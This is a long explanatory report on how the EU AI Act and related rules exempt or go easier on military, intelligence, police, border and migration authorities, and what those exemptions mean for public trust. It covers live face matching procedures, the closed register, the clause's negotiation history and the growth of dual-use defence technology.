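# Exemptions for the State and Security Services in AI Rules, and Their Effects on Trust

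## What counts as an exemption, and why states write them

Most laws and official rules on artificial intelligence place heavier duties on companies and civilian agencies than on armed forces, intelligence services, police and, in some countries, official media. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans a handful of AI practices and attaches duties to "high-risk" ones, does not cover military or national security uses. United States federal rules on government AI and Chinese rules on generative AI also have gaps. In this report, "exemption" means any arrangement that frees a public body from a duty others owe, whether a legislature wrote it into the statute or an authority never enforces the rule.

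Face matching is a good example of this pattern. A program compares each face captured by a camera with a stored list. The EU calls this remote biometric identification when it happens at a distance and without people's active involvement. It is "real-time" if the comparison happens almost immediately, rather than in a later search through recordings.

A Dutch supermarket once used facial recognition at its entrance, scanning everyone who came in to find people whom shops had banned. When it wanted to switch the system back on after a pause, the Dutch Data Protection Authority issued a formal warning, according to EFDPO's *Dutch DPA issues Formal Warning to a Supermarket* (2021). The obstacle was general data protection law, because the shop had neither its customers' explicit consent nor a legal basis in substantial public interest. The AI Act's ban on live face matching would not have stopped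 the shop, because that ban covers law enforcement. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a shopping mall looking for shoplifters on its own account is not doing law enforcement. The mall will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, but only from 2 December 2027. A 2026 amendment set that date, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

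The Act forbids the same mall from running the same search on behalf of the police. Police may use live matching in public places only to find missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A court or independent authority must approve each use.

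An intelligence service, or a private firm working for one, can run the same program on the same street with none of these duties, because the AI Act does not apply to that use. The firm that sells the software for both police and intelligence work must still build it to the Act's standards, so the intelligence service gets a compliant tool.

So more official users do not always have lighter duties. On live matching, the AI Act restricts the police more than the shop, though a different law stops the shop. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has one regime for general use, one for criminal law enforcement and one for the three intelligence services, as the UK regulator explains in ICO's *Which legal framework will my organisation be processing under?*. The intelligence regime covers those services and whoever processes data for them. A police force that handles data for national security purposes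 is not covered, according to ICO's *Scope and key definitions*. The British test therefore depends mostly on who the user is, which an outsider can usually establish, whereas the AI Act's test depends on what the user is doing, for which an outsider often has only the user's word.

### Five forms of exemption

Lawyers, officials and campaigners use "exemption" for arrangements that work quite differently. The table separates five.

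| Form | Who decides | Who can check the decision | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope exclusion:** a whole field lies outside the law | The legislature draws the line; day to day, the agency judges which side its work falls on | A court, if somebody brings a case | None under that law |
| **Conditional exception:** the law permits an otherwise forbidden act on stated terms | The legislature sets the terms; often a judge or independent authority approves each use | The approving body, regulators, a trial court | A request, a decision, a case file |
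| **Waiver or self-certification:** an official lifts a duty, or the regulated body finds that the duty does not apply to it | The official or the body itself | Superiors, auditors or regulators with access to the reasoning | A written decision or register entry, if the law demands one |
| **Secrecy:** the duty applies but the public cannot see the result | The legislature, or an agency that refuses a request | Regulators with access; a court on appeal | A record, often a shortened one, closed to the public |
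| **Non-enforcement:** the duty applies and nobody acts on a breach | The enforcing authority, often silently | Courts, where individuals can sue | Often none |

The standard example of a scope exclusion is Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agency outside the Act does not have to register its systems, assess their impact or report on them under it. Someone who suspects the agency of passing off police work as national security therefore has no document under the Act to request. They can go to court, but only if they know about the use.

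A conditional exception leaves more checks in place. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires police who search recordings for a suspect's face to ask a judicial or administrative authority for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They must also note each use in the police file, show the file to regulators on request and report every year. But police need no approval to make a first identification of an unknown suspect from "objective and verifiable facts", and they may withhold "sensitive operational data" from regulators and from the annual reports. These rules are among the high-risk duties that do not yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the fields that the postponement covers.

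How much the conditions protect people depends on national criminal law. *The AI Act isn't enough*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that police could identify protesters from recordings even without suspicion of a crime. That warning is too broad, because Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence. But the European Commission's guidelines describe a similar case, in which police use street cameras and social media photographs to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the city, an offence carrying up to six months in prison. The Act does not ban that search, though the guidelines add in a footnote that its strict necessity is "questionable" under police data protection law.

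Under the European Commission's text of *Article 49*, a company that concludes its own product is not high-risk must still register it in an EU database, where a regulator can see that conclusion and challenge it. US agencies that waive safeguards for their own AI raise the same question of who can read their reasoning. The clearest case of secrecy is also in Article 49. Providers and public users of high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control must register them with fewer details, in a closed section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

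Non-enforcement is the hardest form of exemption to see in a statute, because the text reads as if no exemption existed. The AI Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but penalties, and the deadline for naming the national authorities that supervise compliance, followed on 2 August. For those six months, anyone harmed by a banned practice could go only to a national court. That gap favoured companies as much as states. Selective enforcement, where an authority applies a rule to some violators and spares others, matters more for this subject. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and used face recognition on protesters, possibly in breach of the AI Act's ban. Hungary had not claimed the national security exclusion, and civil society groups were still urging the Commission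 to open proceedings.

### The case for exemptions

The most familiar argument for exemptions is the need for secrecy. A public register showing which border posts use facial recognition, which lists they search and under what conditions the software fails would help smugglers and foreign intelligence services at least as much as citizens. Records of past operations can do similar damage because they show where an agency tends to look and where it doesn't.

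States also write exemptions because emergencies require speed. A kidnapping or an attack in progress may leave no time for an impact assessment or a hearing, and police will break a rule if obeying it means letting the victim die. Under the AI Act, police who cannot get approval in time may start live face matching without it, but they must request approval within 24 hours.

An exemption can also reflect a view about which government should write the rule. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of the member states, and Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, relies on this to justify the exclusion. On that view, the exclusion determines only who legislates. National parliaments, unlike the EU's product regulators, fund the intelligence services and can arrange to hear secret evidence about them.

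Finally, other laws already govern armed forces and police. Recital 24 of the AI Act describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Act is basically product regulation, which requires a seller to show that a product is safe for the people it affects. A weapon can't meet that requirement because it is designed to harm people. Police in the EU work under a separate data protection directive. As Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, so a state that violates human rights with an exempt AI system remains liable.

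These are good arguments, but the need for secrecy justifies only a closed register that cleared inspectors can read, and the need for speed justifies only approval after the fact. Neither justifies exempting a whole field from the law. Only the arguments from competence and from existing law justify that, and their strength depends on how strong the other law turns out to be. Human rights law mostly works after the harm, when a person who has found out what happened brings a claim, whereas registration and impact assessment come before it. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026) argues that both sides of the EU exemption currently lack the Act's safeguards, so a platform such as Palantir's can operate across both without meaningful EU oversight.

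### The case against

The AI Act, like much AI regulation, imposes stricter duties on uses that can do more harm, but a state exemption reverses this for some of the most coercive uses. A shop that misidentifies someone with facial recognition can turn them away, while police can arrest them and an intelligence service can act on the mistake without the person ever learning why. Defenders of exemptions can fairly reply that states answer to voters, parliaments and constitutional courts in ways that companies don't, but that reply works only where those bodies can find out what the agency did.

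The other main objection concerns who defines the exempt field. EU judges' definition of national security centres on threats to the essential functions of the state, such as terrorism. Vogiatzoglou shows how closely it overlaps with the definition of public security, which is ordinary police work and which the AI Act covers. The two differ largely in how grave and immediate the threat is, and nobody can settle that in advance when a company puts a system on the market. CDT Europe (2024) similarly argues that the Act defines law enforcement so broadly that a government could present much of it as national security.

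Two cases suggest that governments stretch the term "national security" to cover welfare programmes. Spain's government used an algorithm called BOSCO to decide who received help with electricity bills. When the organisation Civio asked for the source code in 2018, the government refused on national security grounds. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to give access. Serbia's government gave the same reason for withholding its welfare algorithm from the country's equality commissioner. Prabu and Wisniak, who report both cases, work for ECNL, a civil society group that campaigns on this issue, and they chose examples that support its campaign. Both cases also predate the AI Act's application and concern access to information, so they don't show how often agencies misuse the Act's own exclusion.

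The governments that benefit from the exemptions also helped draft them. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that journalists reviewed more than 100 documents, including some from meetings of member state ambassadors, and found that France and other countries had lobbied to let police and border authorities use emotion recognition. Greece also sought exclusions from the bans. This doesn't make the exemptions wrong, since interior ministries know things about police work that other drafters don't, but it is a reason to have someone else check what the ministries say they need.

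### Trust, trustworthiness and labels

Trust is what people believe about an authority, and trustworthiness is whether its conduct warrants that belief. Surveys measure trust, while audits, inspections and court records give evidence of trustworthiness. An exemption can change one without changing the other. If nobody outside an agency knows that it has stopped assessing its systems, its conduct may get worse while public confidence stays the same. If regulators can read all of a police register but the public can see none of it, people may assume the worst even if police conduct has not changed.

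In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a city's police install cameras capable of live face matching near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The AI Act allows the police to install these cameras but not to use them to identify passers-by indiscriminately. Someone walking to the doctor cannot tell whether the police are doing so, and may stay away from a camera when its face matching is off or walk past unworried when the police are using it illegally.

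The same problem arises with AI-generated pictures, video and text. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a caption saying that AI made the image. An implicit label is machine-readable and hidden in the file. Some implicit labels are watermarks, which alter the content itself in ways software can detect. Others are provenance metadata, an attached record of the file's origin, the tools that produced it and who edited it. A cryptographic signature can make tampering with that record detectable, but it cannot show that the pictured scene is real. Screenshots don't preserve the metadata, and many platforms strip it on upload. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that AI wasn't used, and even weaker where the law lets some producers, including state bodies, publish without one. Experiments have tested whether people nonetheless see unlabelled content as more authentic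 when other content is labelled.

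## The EU's exclusion of defence and national security

Paragraph 3 of *Article 2* excludes military and security work from the AI Act in three ways. The Act does not affect matters outside EU law, including member states' powers over national security. It does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not apply to systems that never enter the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, for example when an intelligence service sends photographs to a company abroad and receives a list of names. The 2026 amendment to the Act did not change this paragraph. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

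### What the words cover

The word "exclusively" applies to how people supply and use a system, not how it was designed. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers for the public, gets this slightly wrong when it describes exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military or security purposes. By that description, the Act would still cover a translation program designed for hospitals when an army used it to read captured documents, but the actual text exempts the army's use. An earlier compromise text, which Slovenia drew up while it chaired the Council of member state governments, did refer to systems "developed exclusively for military purposes" (quoted in ECNL, 2022).

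A provider's documents would probably determine whether it supplies a system exclusively for security work. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules through a clause in its terms of service if its marketing promotes a high-risk use. That passage concerns high-risk classification, not the security exclusion, but by the same reasoning a company that labels its product "national security only" and then demonstrates it at police trade fairs would not qualify for the exclusion.

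An intelligence service can also buy ordinary commercial software. Under recital 24 (reprinted at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act does not cover the use of a civilian or police product for security purposes, "with or without modification". The seller must still meet the Act's requirements for the product it put on the market, but the service could retrain that product on a secret watchlist or switch off its logs without having to explain either change under the Act.

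The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exemption to private contractors. It also means that a security body is not exempt merely because it is a security body. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat police work aimed at preventing or investigating crime or protecting public security as covered by the Act, along with Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. An army that used AI to rank applicants for civilian office jobs would probably be covered too, since hiring clerks is hard to describe as exclusively defence.

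Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states. Recital 24 of the Act cites it for defence too, and adds that security services have their own operational needs and national rules. But according to the European Commission's guidelines, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a national measure cannot make EU law inapplicable merely because its purpose is national security. Without an exclusion in the Act itself, a government therefore probably could not have relied on the treaty to exempt its contractors.

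A company that sells one system to armies and hospitals remains bound by the Act, although some news reports, such as *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), present the exclusion as total. The defence and national security clause mentions only AI "systems", whereas the exclusion for scientific research mentions "systems or AI models". On that wording, the developer of a general-purpose model keeps its duties for the model even if an army builds on it.

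### One program, three users

Article 2(3) has no express rule for a system that changes hands, but Recital 24 does. Recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves. However, the words "in so far" in Article 2(3) support the same result, because they make the exclusion last only as long as the security purpose does.

Suppose a company builds a program that matches faces in live camera footage against a watchlist, and sells it only to a country's intelligence service. As long as the service uses it to follow suspected foreign spies, the AI Act imposes no obligations on either of them, such as testing its error rates, registering it or assessing its effect on people's rights. National law on the service and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. A parliamentary committee or an intelligence watchdog might notice misuse if national law gives it access to the service's files,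 but AI regulators have no reason to look.

If the service then lends the program to the police for one afternoon to identify people at a demonstration, the Act applies, because it covers even temporary use for law enforcement or public security. Recital 24 makes the police, as the user, responsible for compliance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they must verify that the program complies before they run it. That will be difficult, because nobody was required to write the test reports and technical documents they would need to check.

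In December 2026, the main duty on the police under the Act is to obey its ban on live face matching in public places. The Act allows exceptions for certain purposes, but a demonstration is not in itself one of them. The high-risk duties do not start until 2 December 2027. Even then, the police might argue that the program counts as an older system. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines.

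An informal loan leaves neither the request for approval nor the notice to regulators that a lawful use would, and the marchers cannot tell what software is analysing the camera footage. A defence lawyer is most likely to discover the loan, if the police prosecute somebody and the file shows how they identified the suspect. Regulators are less likely to find it. About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them, and that in some countries several authorities share the work of enforcement.

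The police could also claim that they were protecting national security all along. Investigative journalists have warned that police with "national security concerns" may now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests. This overstates what the text permits, because the Court's definition of national security requires a threat capable of seriously destabilising the country, and few protests pose one. But the warning is fair in practice, because the police or their ministry first judge whether a threat meets that definition.

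The case is harder if the intelligence service keeps the program, scans the crowd itself and passes the names to the police. If it looked for those names so that the police could prosecute, its purpose was not exclusively national security and the Act should apply, but only the service's own files would show why it looked for them.

Finally, the company sells the program to a city that wants to recognise people it has banned from its swimming pools. If the sale takes place after 2 December 2027, the company must first show, through a conformity assessment, that the program meets the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The city has duties as a user, and it also takes on the company's duties if it puts its own name on the program or substantially modifies it. The Act also covers pilot projects. In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality that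 tests face recognition on volunteers during carnival must comply with the Act in full, unless it uses one of the special regimes for supervised testing. General data protection law applies as well, as it did to the Dutch supermarket.

Many more people could notice a breach at this stage, including the market regulator, the data protection authority, a city councillor or a rival bidder, but they would be examining a finished product. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi objects that by the time a military system reaches civilian buyers, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. The data may be classified, or may come from people who never consented. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disagrees that military AI is ungoverned, since armies already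 impose procurement and certification standards that suppliers cannot in practice avoid. Those standards may well catch unreliable software, but an army tests whether a program serves its soldiers, and a program can pass that test while misidentifying far too many swimmers.

### How governments won the clause

Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, traces the exclusion's wording to 2021, when member states sought an almost identical exception in a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications.

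*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the AI Act negotiations, based on a review of Council documents by the journalists' organisation Investigate Europe. It reports that one part of the draft would have let only the military conduct surveillance in public spaces, while France wanted to allow it for any authority that needed it for national security. On 18 November 2022, the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France at a later meeting.

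The word "maintained" suggests that the Council's draft already contained an exclusion, and the Slovenian text shows that governments were working on one about a year earlier. France seems to have defended and widened the clause more than invented it. The clause's supporters included Hungary, but also Sweden and Finland, which campaigners do not usually group with Hungary on civil liberties. This makes it harder to explain the clause as the work of a few states with authoritarian leanings.

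Parliament opposed the exclusion but lost. Its negotiators had wanted some safeguards, such as approval by a national agency or an entry in a public register, to apply even when a state invoked national security. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," an anonymous source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues. Opposition came from the right as well as the left. A lawyer with the conservative EPP group objected that the clause would allow France to ask the Chinese government for satellite pictures.

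The final talks began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted a deal before the European elections and before Hungary took over the chair. That hurry may have helped the governments, but the minutes of ambassadors' meetings record what states asked for, not why Parliament gave way. The French government did not respond to the journalists' questions.

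### The data retention rulings

The clause also departs from a series of cases that governments had largely lost. In *Privacy International*, decided in October 2020, the Court of Justice considered a British law that let ministers order telecommunications companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, it considered French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such data. Governments argued that national security was their responsibility alone. The Court held that EU privacy law still governed what the companies did on the state's orders.

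The Court did allow governments to order general data retention for a limited period when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided that a court or independent body can review the order. In 2022 it ruled that even very serious crime is not equivalent to such a threat, so governments cannot use this exception to fight crime. That ruling came in an Irish case that arose from a murder conviction in which phone data had been part of the evidence. The Court applied the same approach to Germany's retention law later that year.

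Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) departs from these rulings. On her reading, *La Quadrature du Net* limits the national security exception to what the state does without involving a private actor, whereas the AI Act also exempts contractors. She regards the case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above regulations such as the AI Act, so the Court could narrow the clause.

This argument is a weaker challenge to the clause's validity than it looks. The Court was interpreting an existing directive that regulated telecommunications companies, and it refused to let a member state exempt those companies. In the AI Act, the EU legislature itself set the limits of the law. The 2020 rulings do not obviously oblige it to regulate the software of intelligence contractors, just as it was not obliged to pass an AI Act at all. Vogiatzoglou says only that the clause "arguably" conflicts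 with the case law.

She is more persuasive about how courts should read the clause. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly and has its own definition of national security, so a government cannot bring a use within Article 2(3) just by calling it national security. The European Commission's guidelines adopt the Court's definition and exclude road safety and the administration of justice from it. Although not binding, the guidelines make it awkward for a national authority to accept a looser definition.

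The rulings also still apply to personal data, because Article 2(7) does not affect data protection law. Vogiatzoglou concludes that if an intelligence service's program relies on photographs that a private firm or a police force collected, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply to that processing. If the program wrongly identifies someone, that person may therefore have a claim under EU law, even though the AI Act does not give them one.

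Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, goes further and expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. He told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make something legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. He is right about the law, and campaigners who call Article 2(3) a licence for surveillance tend to skip over this point.

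It may not offer much protection. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight mostly begins after the violation, and that the people affected by public-sector AI are often in no position to complain. Spain's BOSCO case supports both arguments, because the court rejected the national security excuse, but only seven years after Civio's request. Constitutional review can also end in approval, as it did in May 2023, when France's constitutional court allowed AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. Ekker's argument works best in countries where courts are quick and independent and the security services disclose what they are doing.

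### Dual-use technology since 2025

Vogiatzoglou thinks the clause may matter little because security agencies depend on commercial developers. Few developers would find it profitable to build a product solely for national security just to avoid the Act. She also expects companies that serve both the commercial and national security markets to build two versions, one compliant and one not. Recital 24 does not require two versions, since a security service may use the compliant one.

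Her forecast about profit dates from December 2024, and the market has been changing. According to the European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025), founders have started more than 230 defence technology companies in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Private investment in European defence and security start-ups passed €5 billion in 2024, five times the 2019 figure. A company that can support itself on military contracts alone has no commercial reason to comply with the AI Act until it wants to sell to civilian customers.

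EU policy now encourages companies to sell to both civilian and military buyers. The roadmap describes many of the technologies reshaping defence as "inherently dual use", meaning that they have civilian and military applications, and it aims to get civilian inventions into weapons programmes faster. It also promises young defence companies easier access to the EU's AI computing centres and to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new products. The European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) had already reminded member states that they could set up such sandboxes for high-risk AI relevant to defence. A purely military system has little need for a sandbox, because the Act does not apply to it, so the offer is most useful for products that will also have civilian buyers.

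EU research funding is also opening to military uses. On 20 November 2025 the European Parliament's industry committee approved a deal, by 49 votes to 7, that opens civilian programmes such as the €93.5 billion Horizon Europe research fund to dual-use projects with military applications. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, called this a diversion of civil funding. The committee defends the change by citing "mutually beneficial spill-over effects" between civilian and military work (European Parliament, 2025). Those benefits are plausible, and the Commission often cites Ukraine's rapid conversion of cheap civilian drones as an example. But whenever military AI spills over into civilian use, the AI Act begins to apply, and someone has to recognise that it does.

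Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, which is true of its articles but not of recital 24. The larger gap is in supervision. Besliu looked at two projects funded by the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research: FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million system for handling cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both also develop dual-use products. One of them, Hensoldt, said that its mission computers and military sensors had not been deployed for civilian purposes, but it did not explain what would stop knowledge or data from passing between its military and civilian work.

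No EU institution tracks such software once the funding ends. A Commission spokesperson said that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Gambula thinks the EU could not copy the Pentagon's central oversight, because defence is the responsibility of the member states, and suggests that they voluntarily adopt shared European standards. Until they do, the company that sells a military program for civilian use and the public body that buys it will usually be the first to know about the new use, and both would take on new duties if they disclosed it.

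## The EU's exceptions for police, border and migration authorities

The AI Act applies to police forces, border guards and migration offices unless they are doing national security work, but many of its rules contain exceptions for them. The most elaborate exception is in Article 5, which bans police from using live face matching in public places unless they follow a procedure it sets out.

### Live face matching, step by step

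Suppose police think a man wanted for armed robbery will pass through the central railway station on Friday evening. They want to compare every face on the station's cameras with his photograph. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current rules.

Police first need one of the permitted purposes: a missing person, a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, an imminent threat to life or safety, a terrorist threat, or a suspect in one of the 16 offences in the Act's Annex II:

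- terrorism, sabotage, and hijacking aircraft or ships
- murder or grievous bodily injury, rape, and kidnapping or hostage-taking
- trafficking in people, drugs, weapons or nuclear material, and the illegal trade in human organs
- sexual exploitation of children
- organised or armed robbery
- environmental crime
- crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court
- membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the others

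The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, which armed robbery should easily meet. A government can raise the maximum sentence for a listed offence to reach the threshold, but it cannot add offences to the list. Broad interpretation of the rules is a more likely problem, because "sabotage" and "environmental crime" cover a lot of conduct, and a terrorist threat need only be "foreseeable".

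The country must also have a law that permits live matching, because Article 5 by itself gives police no power to use it. That law must specify the purposes and offences it covers, who approves requests and who supervises the police. The government must send the law to the European Commission within 30 days of its adoption, so the Commission may see a badly drafted law only after parliament has passed it.

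The police must then write their own assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, covering who will pass the cameras, what harm they could suffer, how officers will supervise the system and what happens if it goes wrong. This requirement applies to the first use. For similar cases, the police can rely on an older assessment or on one by the company that made the system, so an assessment of one station could serve for several. Article 5 has required the assessment since 2 February 2025, but Article 27, which lists its contents, does not apply until 2 December 2027.

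After that the police register the system in an EU database and ask a court, or an independent authority whose decision is binding, to approve this particular use. The court can approve the search only if objective evidence shows that it is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the time, the place and the people sought. This is the strongest safeguard in the procedure because someone outside the police makes the decision. But the court depends on what the police tell it, and the Act does not require anyone to represent the thousands of other passengers.

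In an urgent case, police can start using the system before they have approval, as long as they ask for it within 24 hours, and they can register the system later. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may already have arrested a suspect by then, and the Act has no rule on whether prosecutors can use evidence found during the arrest.

Police may use a match only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and it cannot be the sole basis for a decision with adverse legal effects. That rule would prevent a conviction based on a match alone, but probably not an officer stopping a passenger who looks like the suspect. For most users of remote face matching, the Act will also require two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this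 requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

Finally, the police notify the market regulator and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational data. The Commission publishes yearly totals, which cannot include uses the police never reported. The totals should eventually show how often courts refuse requests, which would be good evidence of whether the need for approval actually limits the police.

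Border guards avoid most of this procedure because Recital 19 excludes border control areas from the meaning of "publicly accessible space". The ban therefore does not cover people queuing at a passport desk.

EU public bodies also face lower fines than companies. The EU's data protection supervisor can fine an agency such as Europol up to €1.5 million for a banned practice, whereas a company risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own police.

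### Emotions, categories and predictions

Article 5 also restricts software that claims to read emotions from faces or voices, but only at work and in education. Police forces therefore cannot use it to monitor the mood of officers on duty, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Act allows them to use it on suspects and border officials to use it on travellers. The Act classes such tools as high-risk, along with lie detectors and software that helps to assess asylum claims, so the duties on testing and oversight will apply later. Since August 2026, users of emotion recognition have had to tell people about it, except where the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

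Biometric categorisation means sorting people by their physical features. The Act forbids using it to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sorting by age or sex, or labelling or filtering lawfully acquired sets of images. The clause on image sets ends with a loose reference to "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which a police lawyer could read as exempting the police from the whole ban. Recital 30 supports a narrower reading, since its example is sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, and a court would probably prefer that reading.

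The ban on crime prediction applies only when police use AI to predict that someone will offend and the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Police may still use AI to support an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A score that combines someone's neighbourhood, age and friends with one confirmed link to a burglary might therefore be legal, even if that link hardly affects the score. The ban does not cover software that predicts where burglaries will happen rather than who will commit them.

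Article 5 bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage, and makes no exception for the police. Another ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. However, according to Recital 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), authorities may still produce such material to investigate crime if national law allows it.

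### Searching recordings

The Act restricts the police much less if they wait until Monday to run the robber's photograph against Friday's recordings, even if they use the same software and cameras. The search must be linked to a crime, but not to one of the 16 in Annex II, so a bicycle theft would qualify. An administrative authority can approve the search, and it need not be independent as long as a court can review its decisions. Only the first identification of a suspect needs no approval, and that is probably the search that matters most to someone caught on camera.

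While the text was being finished, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, objected that the draft let police search recordings without a court's approval and that negotiators had not agreed to this in their December 2023 deal, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. The final text only partly addresses her objection, because it requires approval for some searches but not necessarily from a court.

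There is a reasonable argument for treating recordings more leniently than live footage. Police have long looked through footage after a crime, and a later search can't be used to pick people out of a crowd as they walk past. But the Act does not specify how long the delay must be before matching no longer counts as real-time. Its definition of real-time matching includes "limited short delays", to stop police from evading the ban by pausing briefly. Matching done after an hour's delay at an all-day demonstration might count as either real-time or retrospective.

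### The closed register and the emergency waiver

The EU database has a closed section for police, border and migration systems, where entries contain less information than those in the public section. The company supplying a system leaves out what data it uses and how it works. The authorities using it leave out the summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments, which other public bodies have to enter.

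The public cannot open the register, so secrecy is no reason to leave the assessments out of it. Supervisors can still see the results because Article 27 generally requires the police to send them. Defence lawyers and journalists have no such access and may not even learn that the system exists.

Article 46 adds a waiver for systems that have not completed their conformity assessment. A market regulator can temporarily authorise such a system for exceptional reasons of public security, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. Police facing an urgent threat can start using the system before the regulator has decided. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results. Other governments and the Commission have 15 days to object to an authorisation, although police can withhold sensitive operational data from them.

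### New dates for high-risk systems

The amending regulation moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, as the table shows. Sources written before July 2026 probably give the old date.

| Rule | Original timetable | Timetable now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live face matching by police | From 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
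| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | In use or on sale before 2 August 2026; must comply by 2 August 2030 | In use or on sale before 2 December 2027; must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI in large EU border, migration and police databases | In use or on sale before 2 August 2027; must comply by 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

According to the regulation's recitals, the delay occurred because technical standards were late and some member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The postponement applies to private employers and banks as well as the police, but it has a large effect on the police because of how the regulation defines an older system.

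Under recital 39, the deadline for compliance depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale or into use. If a company sells its first copy of a face search program in November 2027 and a police force buys another copy in 2029, the force has until August 2030 to comply, provided the design has not changed significantly. Until then, the force does not have to follow the rule on getting approval to search recordings, unless national law already requires it. Companies therefore have a reason to launch a product before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning it afterwards, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

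The rules for old systems are more lenient for private users than for the police. A shopping centre using the same program as the police has no final deadline to comply, and the high-risk duties apply only if the program's design changes significantly.

AI in the databases that EU border guards, police and migration offices share has the longest time to comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives any AI in these systems before August 2027 until the end of 2030. *Annex X*, on the same site, lists the laws that set up the databases, beginning with the Schengen Information System, through which national authorities circulate alerts about people and objects. Many of the people whose data the systems hold are foreigners who have no vote in the EU and are badly placed to complain about the delay.

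The December 2030 compliance deadline covers only parts of the shared databases. Other older systems have until August 2030, and a model first sold after 2 December 2027 must comply from the start. Article 5's bans apply to both old and new systems. Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* therefore overstates the exemption when it describes it as total, until at least 2031, for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities.

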